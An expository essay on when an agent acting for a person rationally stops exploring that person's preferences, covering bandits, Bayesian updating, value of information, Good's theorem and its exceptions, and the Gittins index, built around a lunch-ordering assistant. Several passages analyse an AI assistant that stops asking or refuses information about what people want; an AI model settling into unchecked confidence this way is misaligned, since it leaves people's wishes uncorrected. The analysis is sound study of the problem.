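# Certainty about human preferences and the value of continued exploration

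## What does it mean to explore what people want?

An agent that acts for someone else has to find out what that person wants, and usually nobody can write it all down in advance, so the agent has to learn as it acts. It learns some of what it needs from actions it would have taken anyway. To learn the rest, it has to explore, which means choosing an action (such as trying something, asking a question or waiting) at least partly for what the agent will learn from it. Exploring takes time that the agent could have spent on whatever already looked best. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists have studied this trade-off for decades. It becomes awkward when the unknown is a person's preferences, because an agent that has grown sure of them has no obvious reason to keep checking, even though it may be wrong.

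Suppose an assistant orders lunch for one person every day. It can order a familiar dish, which the person likes well enough and which scores 0.5, or a new dish, which scores 1 if the person loves it and 0 if they dislike it. In the simplest version, one lunch is enough to tell which. Scores like these make up a *reward function*, a rule that gives every outcome a number. Two reward functions fit everything the assistant has seen so far, so it can't yet tell which one the person has.

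An assistant that is unsure what a person wants can still assign probabilities. Before the first order, for example, it might give the person a 0.4 probability of loving the new dish. This is its *prior*. After seeing evidence, it uses Bayes' rule to update the prior to a *posterior*. It multiplies each possibility's prior probability by the probability of the evidence if that possibility were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

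*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard model of this kind of choice, the *bandit*, named after the slot machines a gambler chooses between. An agent chooses repeatedly from the same options, each with an unknown average reward, and learns about an option only by choosing it. For example, an online shop can advertise the product that looks most profitable so far, which is *exploitation*, or advertise one that may sell worse in order to learn about its customers, which is *exploration*.

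If only today's lunch mattered, the assistant should exploit by ordering the familiar dish, which has an expected worth of 0.5, compared with 0.4 for the new one. But suppose later lunches matter too, and each day of delay multiplies a lunch's weight by a *discount factor* of 0.9, so that tomorrow's lunch counts for 0.9 and the next day's for 0.81. Ordering the familiar dish forever is then worth 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + ... = 5. Now suppose the assistant orders the new dish once and afterwards sticks with whichever dish proved better. With probability 0.4 the person loves the new dish, and the total is 10. With probability 0.6 today's lunch is worth nothing and the assistant returns to the familiar dish tomorrow, for a total of 4.5. The average is 6.7, which is more than 5, so the assistant should try the new dish even though it expects the person to like it less.

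A policy that gets this sum right is *Bayes-optimal*: it maximises expected total reward under the agent's own prior, with the benefit of future learning counted in. In a simplified form of the definition that Ghavamzadeh and colleagues give, the best achievable value with $t$ steps to go and beliefs $b$ is

$$V_t(b)=\max_a\Big[r(b,a)+\gamma\sum_o P(o\mid b,a)\,V_{t-1}(b')\Big]$$

Here $r(b,a)$ is the immediate reward the agent expects from action $a$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $o$ is anything the agent might observe next, and $b'$ is what it will believe after observing it. Information has value in this formula only because future value depends on $b'$, not because of a separate bonus. This is why the agent can prefer the option it knows less about when two options have the same expected immediate reward. *Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions*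 (2011) proves that, for a broad family of bandits, the less known option is more desirable when immediate payoffs are equal.

A Bayes-optimal assistant can still choose wrongly. In the lunch problem, an assistant that knew the person's taste from the start would average 7, which is 0.3 more than the Bayes-optimal assistant, which has to risk one meal to learn it. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, shows that an unlucky prior can make a Bayesian agent misbehave drastically. He also points out that exploring can lead an agent into traps from which it can't recover. A dish the person is allergic to would be one.

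### Trying, asking and waiting

The assistant can order the new dish and watch what happens, as in a bandit problem. But unlike a gambler, who can count the coins that come out of a slot machine, the assistant never sees how much a person enjoyed lunch. It has to infer that from signs such as a half-full plate or a polite smile.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes a general method for inferring what a person wants from what they do. It treats any behaviour as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody laid the options out, and assumes that the person tends to choose what serves them better. When someone switches a robot off, they could have let it carry on, so the robot should infer that stopping was better than whatever it was about to do. In the simplest case, the probability that the person chooses an option $c$ is proportional to $\exp(\beta\,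 r(c))$, where $r(c)$ is the option's reward and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. A person with a very high $\beta$ almost never picks a worse option, while choices made at $\beta = 0$ carry no information about what the person wants.

The same method applies when the assistant asks a question. Suppose it asks "the usual, or the new one?" and assumes $\beta$ is 4. A person who would love the new dish then names it about 88% of the time, and a person who would dislike it names it about 12% of the time. If the answer is "the new one", the assistant's probability that the person would love the new dish rises from 0.4 to 0.83. If the answer is "the usual", it falls to 0.08. These are large changes from one question, and they depend entirely on the assumed value of $\beta$, which the assistant did not learn from the person.

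Asking a question also has a downside, which in the lunch example is the interruption. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) models this downside as a fixed penalty. At every step the agent chooses an action and decides whether to accept the penalty in order to see the reward. The model is meant for cases such as clinical trials, where finding out how a patient did takes an expensive medical test.

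The assistant can also wait and observe. Jeon and colleagues describe a robot that finds a pristine carpet and infers that people have been avoiding it on purpose. An assistant might draw a similar conclusion from a jar of olives that has sat unopened since spring. Observing takes little effort, but the person may not know what they like either. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study a robot that sees which options a person picks but not how the options turned out, while the person is still learning. They found that, with the robot's help, someone whose choices reveal more about what they have just experienced can do better than someone who performs better alone.

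Sometimes an assistant can explore what a person wants only by waiting. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) models an assistant that can learn nothing about the person's reward function until the person communicates all of it at a random time. Such an assistant explores by not committing itself before then.

### The argument that a confident agent stops

After the assistant asks its question and hears "the usual", its probability that the person would love the new dish is 0.08. By the earlier calculation, one trial of the new dish is now worth just under 5, down from 6.7, while the familiar dish is worth exactly 5. So, if it can't ask again, the assistant orders the familiar dish. Eating that dish reveals nothing about the new one, so the assistant makes the same choice every day after that. Yet about 12% of the people who would love the new dish also answer "the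 usual". Even though the assistant's arithmetic is correct, they get 0.5 a day for the rest of their lives when they could have had 1.

The general argument has four premises.

1. Evidence makes the agent confident about what people want.
2. Exploring is worth only what it might change.
3. So a confident agent stops exploring.
4. If its belief is wrong, nothing then corrects it.

The second premise is the classical view of information, which measures its value by how much exploring is expected to improve future decisions (Dearden, Friedman and Andre, 2013, *Model based Bayesian Exploration*). The third premise follows from the first two, but it is listed separately because people dispute it separately. All four premises look plausible, but each will need testing because each has known exceptions.

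If people's preferences keep changing, a machine may never become confident about them, however much evidence it gathers. In an assistance game, a person and a machine share a reward that depends on a preference only the person can observe. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a version in which that preference may change from round to round. Sajid and Tigas (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, report a related pattern in simulated agents, which formed confident preferences and acted on them in a constant environment but stayed uncertain and kept exploring in a volatile one. These were the agents' own preferences, so the result is only suggestive about learning someone else's. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, raises the concern that an artificial agent might not value learning, and that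 even one that does might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences.

Whether an agent that is confident about what people want should stop exploring depends on whether there is a limit to how good the results can get. Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy (2024), in *Exploration Unbound*, imagine a teacher who pays a student for reciting the digits of π, with a bigger prize for a longer correct string and a bigger fine for a wrong one. If the prizes have a ceiling, then once it is best for the student to repeat the digits they already know, it is best to repeat them every day after that, because the best choice depends only on what the student knows and repeating digits adds no knowledge. This does not hold without a ceiling. For a formal version of that case, Arumugam and colleagues prove that an agent that stops exploring is never optimal, and neither is an agent that always explores. Lunches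 worth between 0 and 1 have a ceiling, but it is less clear whether human satisfaction in general does. Arumugam and colleagues suggest that there may always be a better answer for a language model to find.

As for the last premise, people can object without being asked. The person at lunch can walk into the kitchen and say they're sick of the usual. The assistant didn't seek this evidence, but it can correct a wrong belief as long as that belief can still change.

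### Three reasons for stopping

Suppose the assistant has ordered the familiar dish for a month. There are at least three explanations, and they call for different remedies.

An agent may be certain about what a person wants, meaning that its posterior puts all or nearly all of the probability on one reward function. This doesn't imply that the belief is true. If the probability is exactly 1, no complaint from the person can change the agent's belief, because every other reward function has probability zero and Bayes' rule updates by multiplication. At 0.9999, a complaint can still change the belief, but the agent sees almost no point in looking for one.

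Or it may still be uncertain but expect to lose more by learning than it would gain. The assistant at 0.08 may be in this position. If it asked its question a second time, the answer would have about an 18% chance of canceling the first one and returning the probability to 0.4, where the new dish is worth trying. That makes the second question worth roughly 0.3 on the scale where a good lunch is worth 1, so the assistant rationally keeps quiet if the harm from interrupting is clearly greater than that. Krueger and colleagues find a similar pattern in bandits where the agent takes a penalty each time it observes a reward. The best strategy is to observe for a while and then stop altogether, because an agent that doesn't observe today has the same information tomorrow and less time left to use it. They add that an agent that values only one observation at a time tends to stop too early, since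 a single data point rarely changes which option looks best. Stopping this way can leave the agent on the wrong option permanently, which theorists call incomplete learning. The agent would start exploring again if questions became less disruptive or it had more time to use the answers.

The remaining possibility is that the assistant is uncertain but has no way to learn more. If the restaurant has closed and the person answers every question with "whatever's easiest", the assistant may consider two reward functions equally likely. Knowing which is right would be useful, but nothing it could do or see would tell them apart without a new source of evidence. Chance can also leave an agent with nothing to learn. *Gamifying optimization* (2021) separates uncertainty that comes from chance in the outcome from uncertainty that more information could reduce. If the person's appetite for the new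 dish varies randomly from day to day, the assistant can know the exact odds and still be unable to predict whether the person will want it on Thursday.

None of these is the same as behaving less randomly, because exploring doesn't require randomness. An assistant that decides on Sunday to order the new dish on Monday is exploring, even though its decision involves no chance. *Where Do Human Heuristics Come From?* (2019) calls this directed exploration, which seeks information about the parts of the world that are uncertain but learnable, whereas random exploration just adds some chance to the choice. People seem to use both. In experiments that vary how many choices remain, *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) reports more variable behaviour when more choices lie ahead. It also treats as a serious possibility that some of what looks like noise has structure that the usual models miss.

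The confusion comes up most often with language models. Engineers who train them by reinforcement, rewarding good outputs to make them more likely, track a quantity called entropy. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) defines it as the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text, averaged over many prompts. The paper describes a common failure called "entropy collapse", in which entropy drops fast and the model's exploration suffers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports one such run, in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps, and describes the agent as having stopped exploring.

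That is fair if exploring means trying varied outputs. But entropy measures how varied the model's outputs are, not how uncertain it is about what a person wants, and a low value doesn't show that anyone considered learning more and decided it wasn't worth it. The training method alone can determine whether entropy collapses. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the collapse to the way certain algorithms update the model, and finds that GRPO, a common one, loses entropy, while DAPO and GSPO tend to preserve it.

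## How much is it worth to learn more about what someone wants?

An assistant can't tell whether a question justifies an interruption without some measure of what the answer is worth. Decision theorists define the *value of information* as the expected best payoff after learning, minus the best expected payoff now. If $a$ ranges over the available actions, $U(a)$ is what an action turns out to be worth to the person, and $e$ ranges over the answers the agent might get, then

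$$\text{value of information}=\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a E[U(a)\mid e]\;-\;\max_a E[U(a)]$$

The assistant is ordering a single lunch, and the probability that the person loves the new dish is 0.4. If it chooses now, it orders the usual, which has an expected value of 0.5. If it could first learn whether the person loves the new dish, it would order that dish 40% of the time and get 1, and order the usual otherwise, for an average of 0.7. Learning the truth is therefore worth 0.2. Asking the question from earlier is worth only 0.14, because people answer it in line with their taste about 88% of the time. Both figures grow if the assistant can use the answer at later lunches. The same reasoning explains why it can be worth keeping a choice open until more is known, a benefit economists call option value.

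An answer is valuable only if it might change the decision. The values of separate answers therefore don't always add up, as Holden (2010) points out in *Uncertainty IV*, a set of lecture notes on decision-making. Suppose the person loves the new dish only if they like both chilli and coconut, and the assistant gives each a probability of 0.45, independently. Learning about chilli alone is worth nothing, because even if the person likes it, the expected value of the new dish rises only to 0.45, and the usual is still better. The same goes for coconut. But there is a 20% chance that the person likes both, in which case the new dish is better by 0.5, so learning about both is worth about 0.1. If asking has even a slight downside, an agent that weighs questions one at a time, which Holden calls "myopic", never asks about chilli or coconut.

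### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that learning more never lowers an agent's expected utility if the agent maximises expected utility, is certain to update by Bayes' rule, and loses nothing by learning. The agent can still be unlucky and get a misleading answer. Ramsey had already proved much the same thing in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a note published long after his death.

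The proof is short. An agent that chooses now has to pick one action and keep it whatever the answer would have been. An agent that learns first can pick a different action for each answer. Since the agent's present expectation for an action is the average of its expectations after each possible answer, the comparison comes down to

$$\max_a \sum_e P(e)\,E[U(a)\mid e]\;\le\;\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a E[U(a)\mid e]$$

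The left side is the value of choosing now, and the right side is the value of learning first. Schwarz sums up the step in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* by saying that the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima. The two sides are equal only if one action is best whatever the answer is.

Evidence about people is often less clear-cut than an answer to a question. The assistant may only glimpse someone's face as they take the first bite, and end up 70% sure that it saw a smile. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends Good's result to an agent that updates on uncertain evidence like this.

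Good's theorem doesn't set a level of confidence above which learning stops being worthwhile. If some possible answer would change the agent's choice, and getting the answer has no downside, then getting it has positive value even to an agent that is 99.9% sure. So the argument that a confident agent stops exploring only works if exploring has some downside, which must then be weighed against the size of the benefit.

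### Booking a hotel

Neth takes an example from Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). Rob, an artificial assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob doesn't know how much she would like it and considers every value between −40 and 60 equally likely. Not booking is worth 0, and booking at once has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks first and Alice answers truthfully, there is a 60% chance that she says yes, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average. There is a 40% chance that she says no, and Rob doesn't book. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking at once.

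Now suppose Rob is more confident, and considers every value between −10 and 90 equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40. Asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob should still ask, but the gain has fallen from 8 to 0.5. (Unreliable answers can make it better for Rob not to let Alice decide.)

The gain falls so much because the mistakes that asking prevents become both rarer and smaller. In the first case, Rob has a 40% chance of booking a hotel that Alice would rather not have, and those bookings are worth −20 on average, so asking saves 0.4 × 20 = 8. In the second case, the chance is 10% and the average loss is 5, so asking saves 0.5. The chance and the average loss are each a quarter of what they were, so the gain is a sixteenth of what it was.

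### How fast the value falls

A uniform distribution has hard cutoffs, but an agent rarely has grounds for ruling out every value below −10. Beliefs built from many noisy observations often look more like a normal distribution (the bell curve), which has no cutoffs. Suppose the agent believes that a plan's worth to the person is normally distributed with mean $m$ and spread (standard deviation) $s$, and that the alternative is worth 0.

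If $m$ is positive, an agent that learns nothing more goes ahead with the plan. An agent that learned the exact worth would go ahead only if it was positive. So perfect information is worth the average loss that it prevents, where $\varphi$ is the standard bell curve and $\Phi(x)$ is the area under it to the left of $x$:

$$\int_{-\infty}^{-m/s}-(m+sz)\,\varphi(z)\,dz \;=\; s\,\varphi(m/s)-m\,\Phi(-m/s)$$

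If $m$ is negative the agent would decline the plan, and the same calculation gives the average benefit it would miss. Both cases fit one formula:

$$\text{value of perfect information}=s\,\varphi(m/s)-|m|\,\Phi(-|m|/s)$$

With $m$ fixed at 1, the value falls as follows.

| Spread $s$ | Chance that the plan is worse than the alternative | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 |
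| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.0000018 |

Halving the spread once cuts the value by a factor of about 20, and halving it again cuts the value by a factor of more than 2,000. Each halving also takes more work than the last. If the agent learns from independent, equally noisy answers, it needs about four times as many to halve the spread.

Suppose asking a question reduces the agent's payoff by 0.001, a thousandth of the plan's expected value. The agent then has no reason to ask once $s$ falls below about 0.41, where it still assigns a 0.7% chance to the plan being a mistake. If the loss is a millionth instead, the cutoff falls only to about 0.24, where the chance of a mistake is roughly 1 in 50,000. Raising the stakes a thousandfold while keeping the loss at 0.001 has the same effect.

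If each question lowers utility by a fixed amount, however small, the agent will stop asking before it reaches certainty, because the value of perfect information goes to zero as its uncertainty shrinks, while the loss from asking stays the same. This holds even if the agent plans several questions ahead. No series of questions can be worth more than knowing the exact truth, so once that is worth less than the loss from one question, any plan that involves asking is worse than not asking.

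But these are all the agent's own estimates. If it believes $s$ is 0.25 when the evidence supports 1, perfect information is worth about 46,000 times as much as the agent thinks. The formula takes $s$ as given, so an agent that relies on it has no separate reason to check whether its confidence is justified.

### When a little information is worth nothing

The calculations so far have been for perfect information, but an assistant can usually get only imperfect information. Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has no marginal value.

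In the lunch example, let $q$ be the probability that the person's answer matches their taste. At $q$ = 0.5 the answer is noise, and at $q$ = 1 it is always right. The assistant starts with a 0.4 probability that the person loves the new dish, and for a single lunch, the new dish is worth ordering only if that probability is at least 0.5. If $q$ is below 0.6, even the answer "the new one" doesn't raise the probability to 0.5, so the assistant orders the usual either way and the question is worth nothing. Above 0.6, the question is worth $0.5q-0.3$, which reaches 0.2 when the answer is always right.

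*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) generalizes this intuition. When there are finitely many actions, each is best over a range of beliefs, and information that can't move the agent's belief out of its current range is worthless. The effect is stronger for a confident agent. An assistant that gives the new dish a probability of 0.08 needs an answer at least 92% reliable to change its choice for a single lunch. With many lunches ahead, a smaller shift in belief could justify a trial, but a sufficiently weak answer would still change nothing.

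The result also holds when actions vary smoothly. Suppose the assistant is deciding how much chilli to add, and the harm is the square of its error. A hint that moves its estimate up or down by 0.1 reduces the expected harm by 0.01, while one that moves it by 0.01 reduces the harm by only 0.0001. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) explains that the theorem requires the best action to change continuously with the agent's beliefs, and the evidence not to become informative too quickly. An agent with no information acts the same way after every signal, so a slight change in how likely each signal is makes no difference. The agent's action also changes slightly, but this adds very little because the original action was already the best and payoffs are nearly flat around a maximum.

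This means an agent shouldn't judge the value of exploration by its first small step. If a little evidence takes time or effort to gather and is worth almost nothing, a small experiment can be a waste even when a larger one would be worthwhile. For example, an assistant that adds one extra chilli flake learns almost nothing about whether the person likes spicy food. Chade and Schlee list several consequences for markets, including that people won't buy small quantities of information and that their demand for it can jump when the price changes.

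The conditions do matter, however. If the assistant starts at exactly 0.5, so that the two dishes are tied, any answer better than noise has positive value, because the slightest push decides the choice. The way evidence accumulates matters too. Chade and Schlee compare two kinds of experiment in which the agent sees the truth through normally distributed noise. Let $\theta$ be the amount of exploring, $x$ the unknown quantity and $\varepsilon$ the noise:

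$$y=\theta x+\varepsilon \qquad\text{or}\qquad y=\sqrt{\theta}\,x+\varepsilon$$

On the left, $\theta$ could be how far a firm moves its price from one that reveals nothing about demand. The theorem can apply here, in which case a small move has no marginal value. On the right, $\theta$ acts like a number of independent observations, and the first small amount of information can have value. Chade and Schlee consider the second kind of model reasonable for a consumer learning about a product's quality, but less so for a firm learning about demand. They add that economists know very little about how to choose between such models.

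*A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2007) gives a condition that depends only on the evidence, not on the decision-maker's preferences. The first small amount of information has no marginal value for any decision-maker if the condition holds, but it has some for at least one set of payoffs if the condition fails.

Whitmeyer shows that the result can fail if the agent is free to choose the form of its evidence. He measures the amount of information by how far it is expected to move the agent's beliefs. If the agent picks the most useful evidence of each amount, the marginal value at zero is positive. If the evidence instead takes the least useful form, the marginal value at zero is almost always zero. For example, a faint hint and a 1% chance of learning the whole truth both provide little information on average,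 but the hint may never change a decision, while the 1% chance is worth 1% of the value of learning the whole truth. So an assistant that can ask only one short question may do better to ask one that would occasionally reveal the full answer than one that always shifts its belief a little.

### Where Good's theorem fails

Good assumed that learning affects only the agent's beliefs, but sometimes it also affects what the options are worth. In Schwarz's example, someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography can first read a free summary that reveals the villain, but reading it would spoil the novel. Asking people about their preferences can also make an option worth less. If an assistant asks someone whether they would like a surprise party next Friday, the party will no longer be a surprise.

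Information can also hurt when someone has already set up the payoffs based on what you would choose without it. In another of Schwarz's examples, a psychologist predicts which of two boxes you would pick with no further information and puts a dollar in it. Without more information, you can expect to get the dollar. You are then given a note that is 90% likely to name the right box. If you read it, you will follow it, and your expected payoff drops to 90 cents. The example assumes causal decision theory, on which you judge an act by what it would cause.

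#### Caution about bad outcomes

Good's theorem can also fail for agents that don't maximise expected utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended risk-weighted expected utility, a rule that lets an agent give extra weight to the worst outcomes. The agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function $r$ of the probability of doing at least that well. If $r(x)=x$, this is ordinary expected utility. An agent with $r(x)=x^2$ is cautious and counts a 50% chance of an improvement as 25%.

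*Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) shows how such an agent can refuse free information. Suppose that in a draw with 100 tickets, a safe lottery pays \$1,000 on every ticket, while a risky one pays nothing on ticket 1, \$2,000 on tickets 2 to 11, and \$1,000 on the rest. If the agent values money in proportion to its amount and uses $r(x)=x^2$, the risky lottery is worth 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.1² × 1,000, or about 990, so the agent prefers the safe one. Someone then offers to tell the agent whether its ticket is among the first 11. If it is, the risky lottery becomes worth about 1,653 and the agent switches. If it isn't, both lotteries pay the same. Accepting the information therefore amounts to choosing the risky lottery, which the agent currently considers worse, so it refuses.

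Buchak's explanation is that evidence which can change a decision nearly always carries some risk of changing it for the worse. For an agent that maximises expected utility, the potential benefit always outweighs this risk, but for a more cautious agent it may not. Neth suggests that designers might reasonably want machines to pay special attention to the worst case, but those machines could have a reason not to find out what people want.

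#### Probabilities the agent can't pin down

Sometimes an agent doesn't know enough to settle on a single probability, so it works with a range instead. Suppose the assistant knows that exactly 60% of people similar to this person love the new dish. It can ask a friend of theirs, but for all it knows, the friend could be anything from always wrong to always right. Before asking, it would order the new dish, which is worth 0.6. After asking, whatever the friend says, the probability that the person loves the dish could be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the assistant judges each option by its worst case, it now orders the usual, which is worth 0.5. It prefers not to ask because it can predict that asking would lead it to switch from an option worth 0.6 to one worth 0.5.

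The problem arises because the assistant decides again after hearing the answer. If it could commit to a plan in advance, it could plan to ignore the friend. Whitmeyer studies a worst-case agent that chooses its whole plan beforehand and finds that more information is useful to it. Campbell-Moore and Salow note that an agent that sticks to its earlier plans would not need to avoid evidence, though they regard this as a somewhat trivial way to rescue Good's result.

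#### Doubt about one's own reasoning

Even an agent that has precise probabilities and maximises expected utility can have a reason to refuse free information. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, points out that Good's proof requires the agent to be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule, and not just to do so.

He imagines Ann, who is about to bet on the second of two flips of a coin that may be biased. She can see the first flip before she bets. If it lands heads, she should give heads a probability of 2/3 on the second flip, and a modest bet on heads is then worth 1/3 of a dollar on average. But Ann thinks there is a probability $\varepsilon$ that she will overreact and take a much riskier bet, which wins \$2 or loses \$10 and is worth −\$2 on average. The same applies if the first flip lands tails. If she bets without looking, she can do no better than 0. Looking is therefore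 worth

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(1-\varepsilon)-2\varepsilon$$

This is negative if $\varepsilon$ is more than 1/7. Ann may never overreact, but the possibility is enough to make her better off not looking.

Neth proves that any doubt of this kind, however small, makes free information harmful for some set of choices, as long as the agent's lapses aren't correlated with which action is really best. On the same assumption, doubt never makes information more valuable than it would be to an agent that trusted itself completely. An artificial agent may well have such doubts because, as Neth notes, exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general. Real machines can at best approximate it, and a sufficiently advanced one would probably know this.

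When an agent has less to gain from asking, a smaller chance of mishandling the answer is enough to make asking not worthwhile. In the normal example with $m$ = 1, suppose that mishandling the answer would make the agent abandon the plan regardless of its merits, and so lose 1 on average. When the spread is 1, perfect information is worth having unless the agent puts the chance of mishandling it above about 8%. When the spread is 0.25, the agent is better off not asking if that chance is even 1 in 500,000, and this is true even if asking has no other drawback.

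## Why can a rational learner stop exploring before it is certain?

The assistant that stopped ordering the new dish still gave the person an 8% chance of loving it, which is a long way from certainty. When a single trial settles the matter, the exact stopping point is easy to find. Let $p$ be the probability that the person loves the new dish and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Ordering the usual forever is worth $0.5/(1-\gamma)$. Trying the new dish once and then keeping whichever is better is worth

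$$\frac{p}{1-\gamma}+(1-p)\,\frac{0.5\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

The second amount is larger only if

$$p>\frac{1-\gamma}{2-\gamma}$$

At a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9.1%, so the assistant at 8% is just below it and would not try the dish. At a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold is about 1%, and the same assistant would try it.

A bad trial loses 0.5 once, while a good one gains 0.5 at every lunch from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, all future lunches together count as much as ten undiscounted ones, so the possible gain is ten times the possible loss. The trial is therefore worthwhile if the odds against a good result are less than ten to one. The threshold is the same for someone who has ten lunches left and doesn't discount.

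The threshold also depends on how good the familiar dish is. If that dish is worth $s$ instead of 0.5, the threshold becomes $s(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma s)$. At a discount factor of 0.9, this is about 29% for a familiar dish worth 0.8 and about 66% for one worth 0.95. An assistant that has found something very good will therefore pass over a dish that the person would probably like even more.

### Bad luck

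So far, one lunch has been enough to reveal whether the person loves the dish. Suppose instead that the assistant sees only how much food is left on the plate, and that this sign is correct 80% of the time. Each clean plate multiplies the odds that the person loves the dish by 4, and each half-full plate divides them by 4.

To find the new threshold, consider an assistant that keeps ordering the dish until bad signs outnumber good ones by one. If this takes $T$ lunches, let $r$ be the average of $\gamma^T$. When the chance of a bad sign is $q$,

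$$r=\gamma\,\big(q+(1-q)\,r^2\big)$$

because the first lunch either ends the trial or leaves the assistant needing two more bad signs than good ones. At a discount factor of 0.9, $r$ is about 0.21 if the person loves the dish and 0.85 if they don't. The trial then beats the usual by $5\,[\,0.79\,p-0.15\,(1-p)\,]$, which is positive only if $p$ is above about 16%. So less reliable evidence makes the assistant give up sooner, at 16% instead of 9.1%.

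If the assistant starts at 40%, one half-full plate takes it down to 14%, and it never orders the dish again. A person who loves the dish has a 20% chance of leaving that plate on the first day, and a 25% chance that bad signs outnumber good ones at some point. More patient assistants make the mistake less often:

| Discount factor | Belief below which the assistant gives up | Excess of bad signs needed, starting from 40% | Chance of giving up on a dish the person loves |
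|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 16% | 1 | 25% |
| 0.99 | 2.1% | 3 | 1.6% |
| 0.999 | 0.22% | 5 | 0.1% |

The opposite mistake, overrating the new dish, corrects itself. If the person dislikes the dish but a few misleading signs persuade the assistant otherwise, the assistant keeps ordering it and keeps seeing food left on the plate until it changes its mind. A learner that underrates an option stops choosing it, and so stops getting the evidence that would correct its belief.

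The assistant's probabilities are sound here. At a discount factor of 0.9, it stops exploring when it believes there is a one in seven chance that the person loves the dish. If the 40% prior was right, exactly one in seven of the people it gives up on do love it.

### The Gittins index

With several uncertain dishes, working out the best plan looks much harder, because every order changes what the assistant knows. In 1979 the statistician John Gittins found a way to break the problem up. The assistant gives each option a score that depends only on what it knows about that option, and always picks the highest score. *A Sampling-Based Method for Gittins Index Approximation* (2023) defines the score, now called the Gittins index, as

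$$\text{index}=\max_{\tau}\;\frac{E\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t R_t\big]}{E\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t\big]}$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward from the $t$-th use of the option, and $\tau$ is a rule for when to give the option up, which may depend on the rewards so far. The index is the highest average reward per unit of discounted time that someone free to quit can get from the option.

In the version of the lunch example where one trial settles everything, the best rule is to quit after one bad lunch and otherwise never. The index then works out at

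$$\frac{p}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

With $p$ at 0.4 and a discount factor of 0.9, the index is 0.87, so the assistant should try the new dish unless the familiar one is worth more than 0.87. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) gives the rule for choosing between an uncertain option and a sure payoff. The best strategy is to experiment while the index exceeds the sure payoff and to avoid the uncertain option once the index falls below it.

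*The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices* (Gittins and Wang, 1992) splits the index into the expected immediate reward and the rest, called the learning component. For the new dish, with an expected immediate reward of 0.4, the learning component is 0.47. For a dish that the assistant knows to be worth exactly 0.4 every day, it is zero. This is why the agent prefers the less known of two options with the same expected immediate reward. When $p$ falls to 0.08, the learning component is still 0.385. The assistant stops exploring even though learning makes up most of the new dish's index, because the total is 0.465, less than the usual dish's 0.5.

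An option's index changes only when the agent tries that option, so the new dish stays at 0.465 while the agent isn't ordering it. The agent will return to it only if the current favourite's index falls below 0.465, which can happen if the favourite's value is also uncertain, but not if it is known to be worth 0.5.

*Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) explains that every known proof of Gittins's result requires an endless future and a constant discount factor, and gives a small counterexample in which an agent has only two choices left. One option has an estimated value of 0 and a variance of 1, and the other has a variance of 1/2. An agent following the index switches to the second option once that option's estimated value passes about 0.082, but the Bayes-optimal agent waits until about 0.116. The difference is small, and in simulations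 with two options and short horizons the two strategies behave almost identically. *The Gittins Index* (2025), a tutorial, recommends the index as a design principle even in some problems where it isn't exactly optimal. A bigger problem for human preferences is the condition that trying one option gives no information about the others. Someone who loves one Thai curry is more likely to love another, so an assistant that scores each dish separately ignores useful information.

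### What economists proved

Economists met the same problem when studying how sellers set prices. In 1974 Michael Rothschild considered a monopolist who doesn't know how demand depends on price, can choose from a finite set of prices, and discounts profits over an endless future. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, summarise his question as whether a seller who follows an optimal policy is certain to end up with complete information about demand. Rothschild showed that in general the seller is not, and may abandon the best price after a disappointing start, just as the assistant abandons the new dish.

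In 1984 Andrew McLennan showed that a rational seller may stop learning about demand even when it can charge any price in a range, rather than choosing from a finite list. His seller knows that one of two straight-line demand curves is correct. Where the curves cross, both predict the same sales, so a seller who charges that price learns nothing. McLennan found cases in which the optimal policy has a positive probability of converging to that price.

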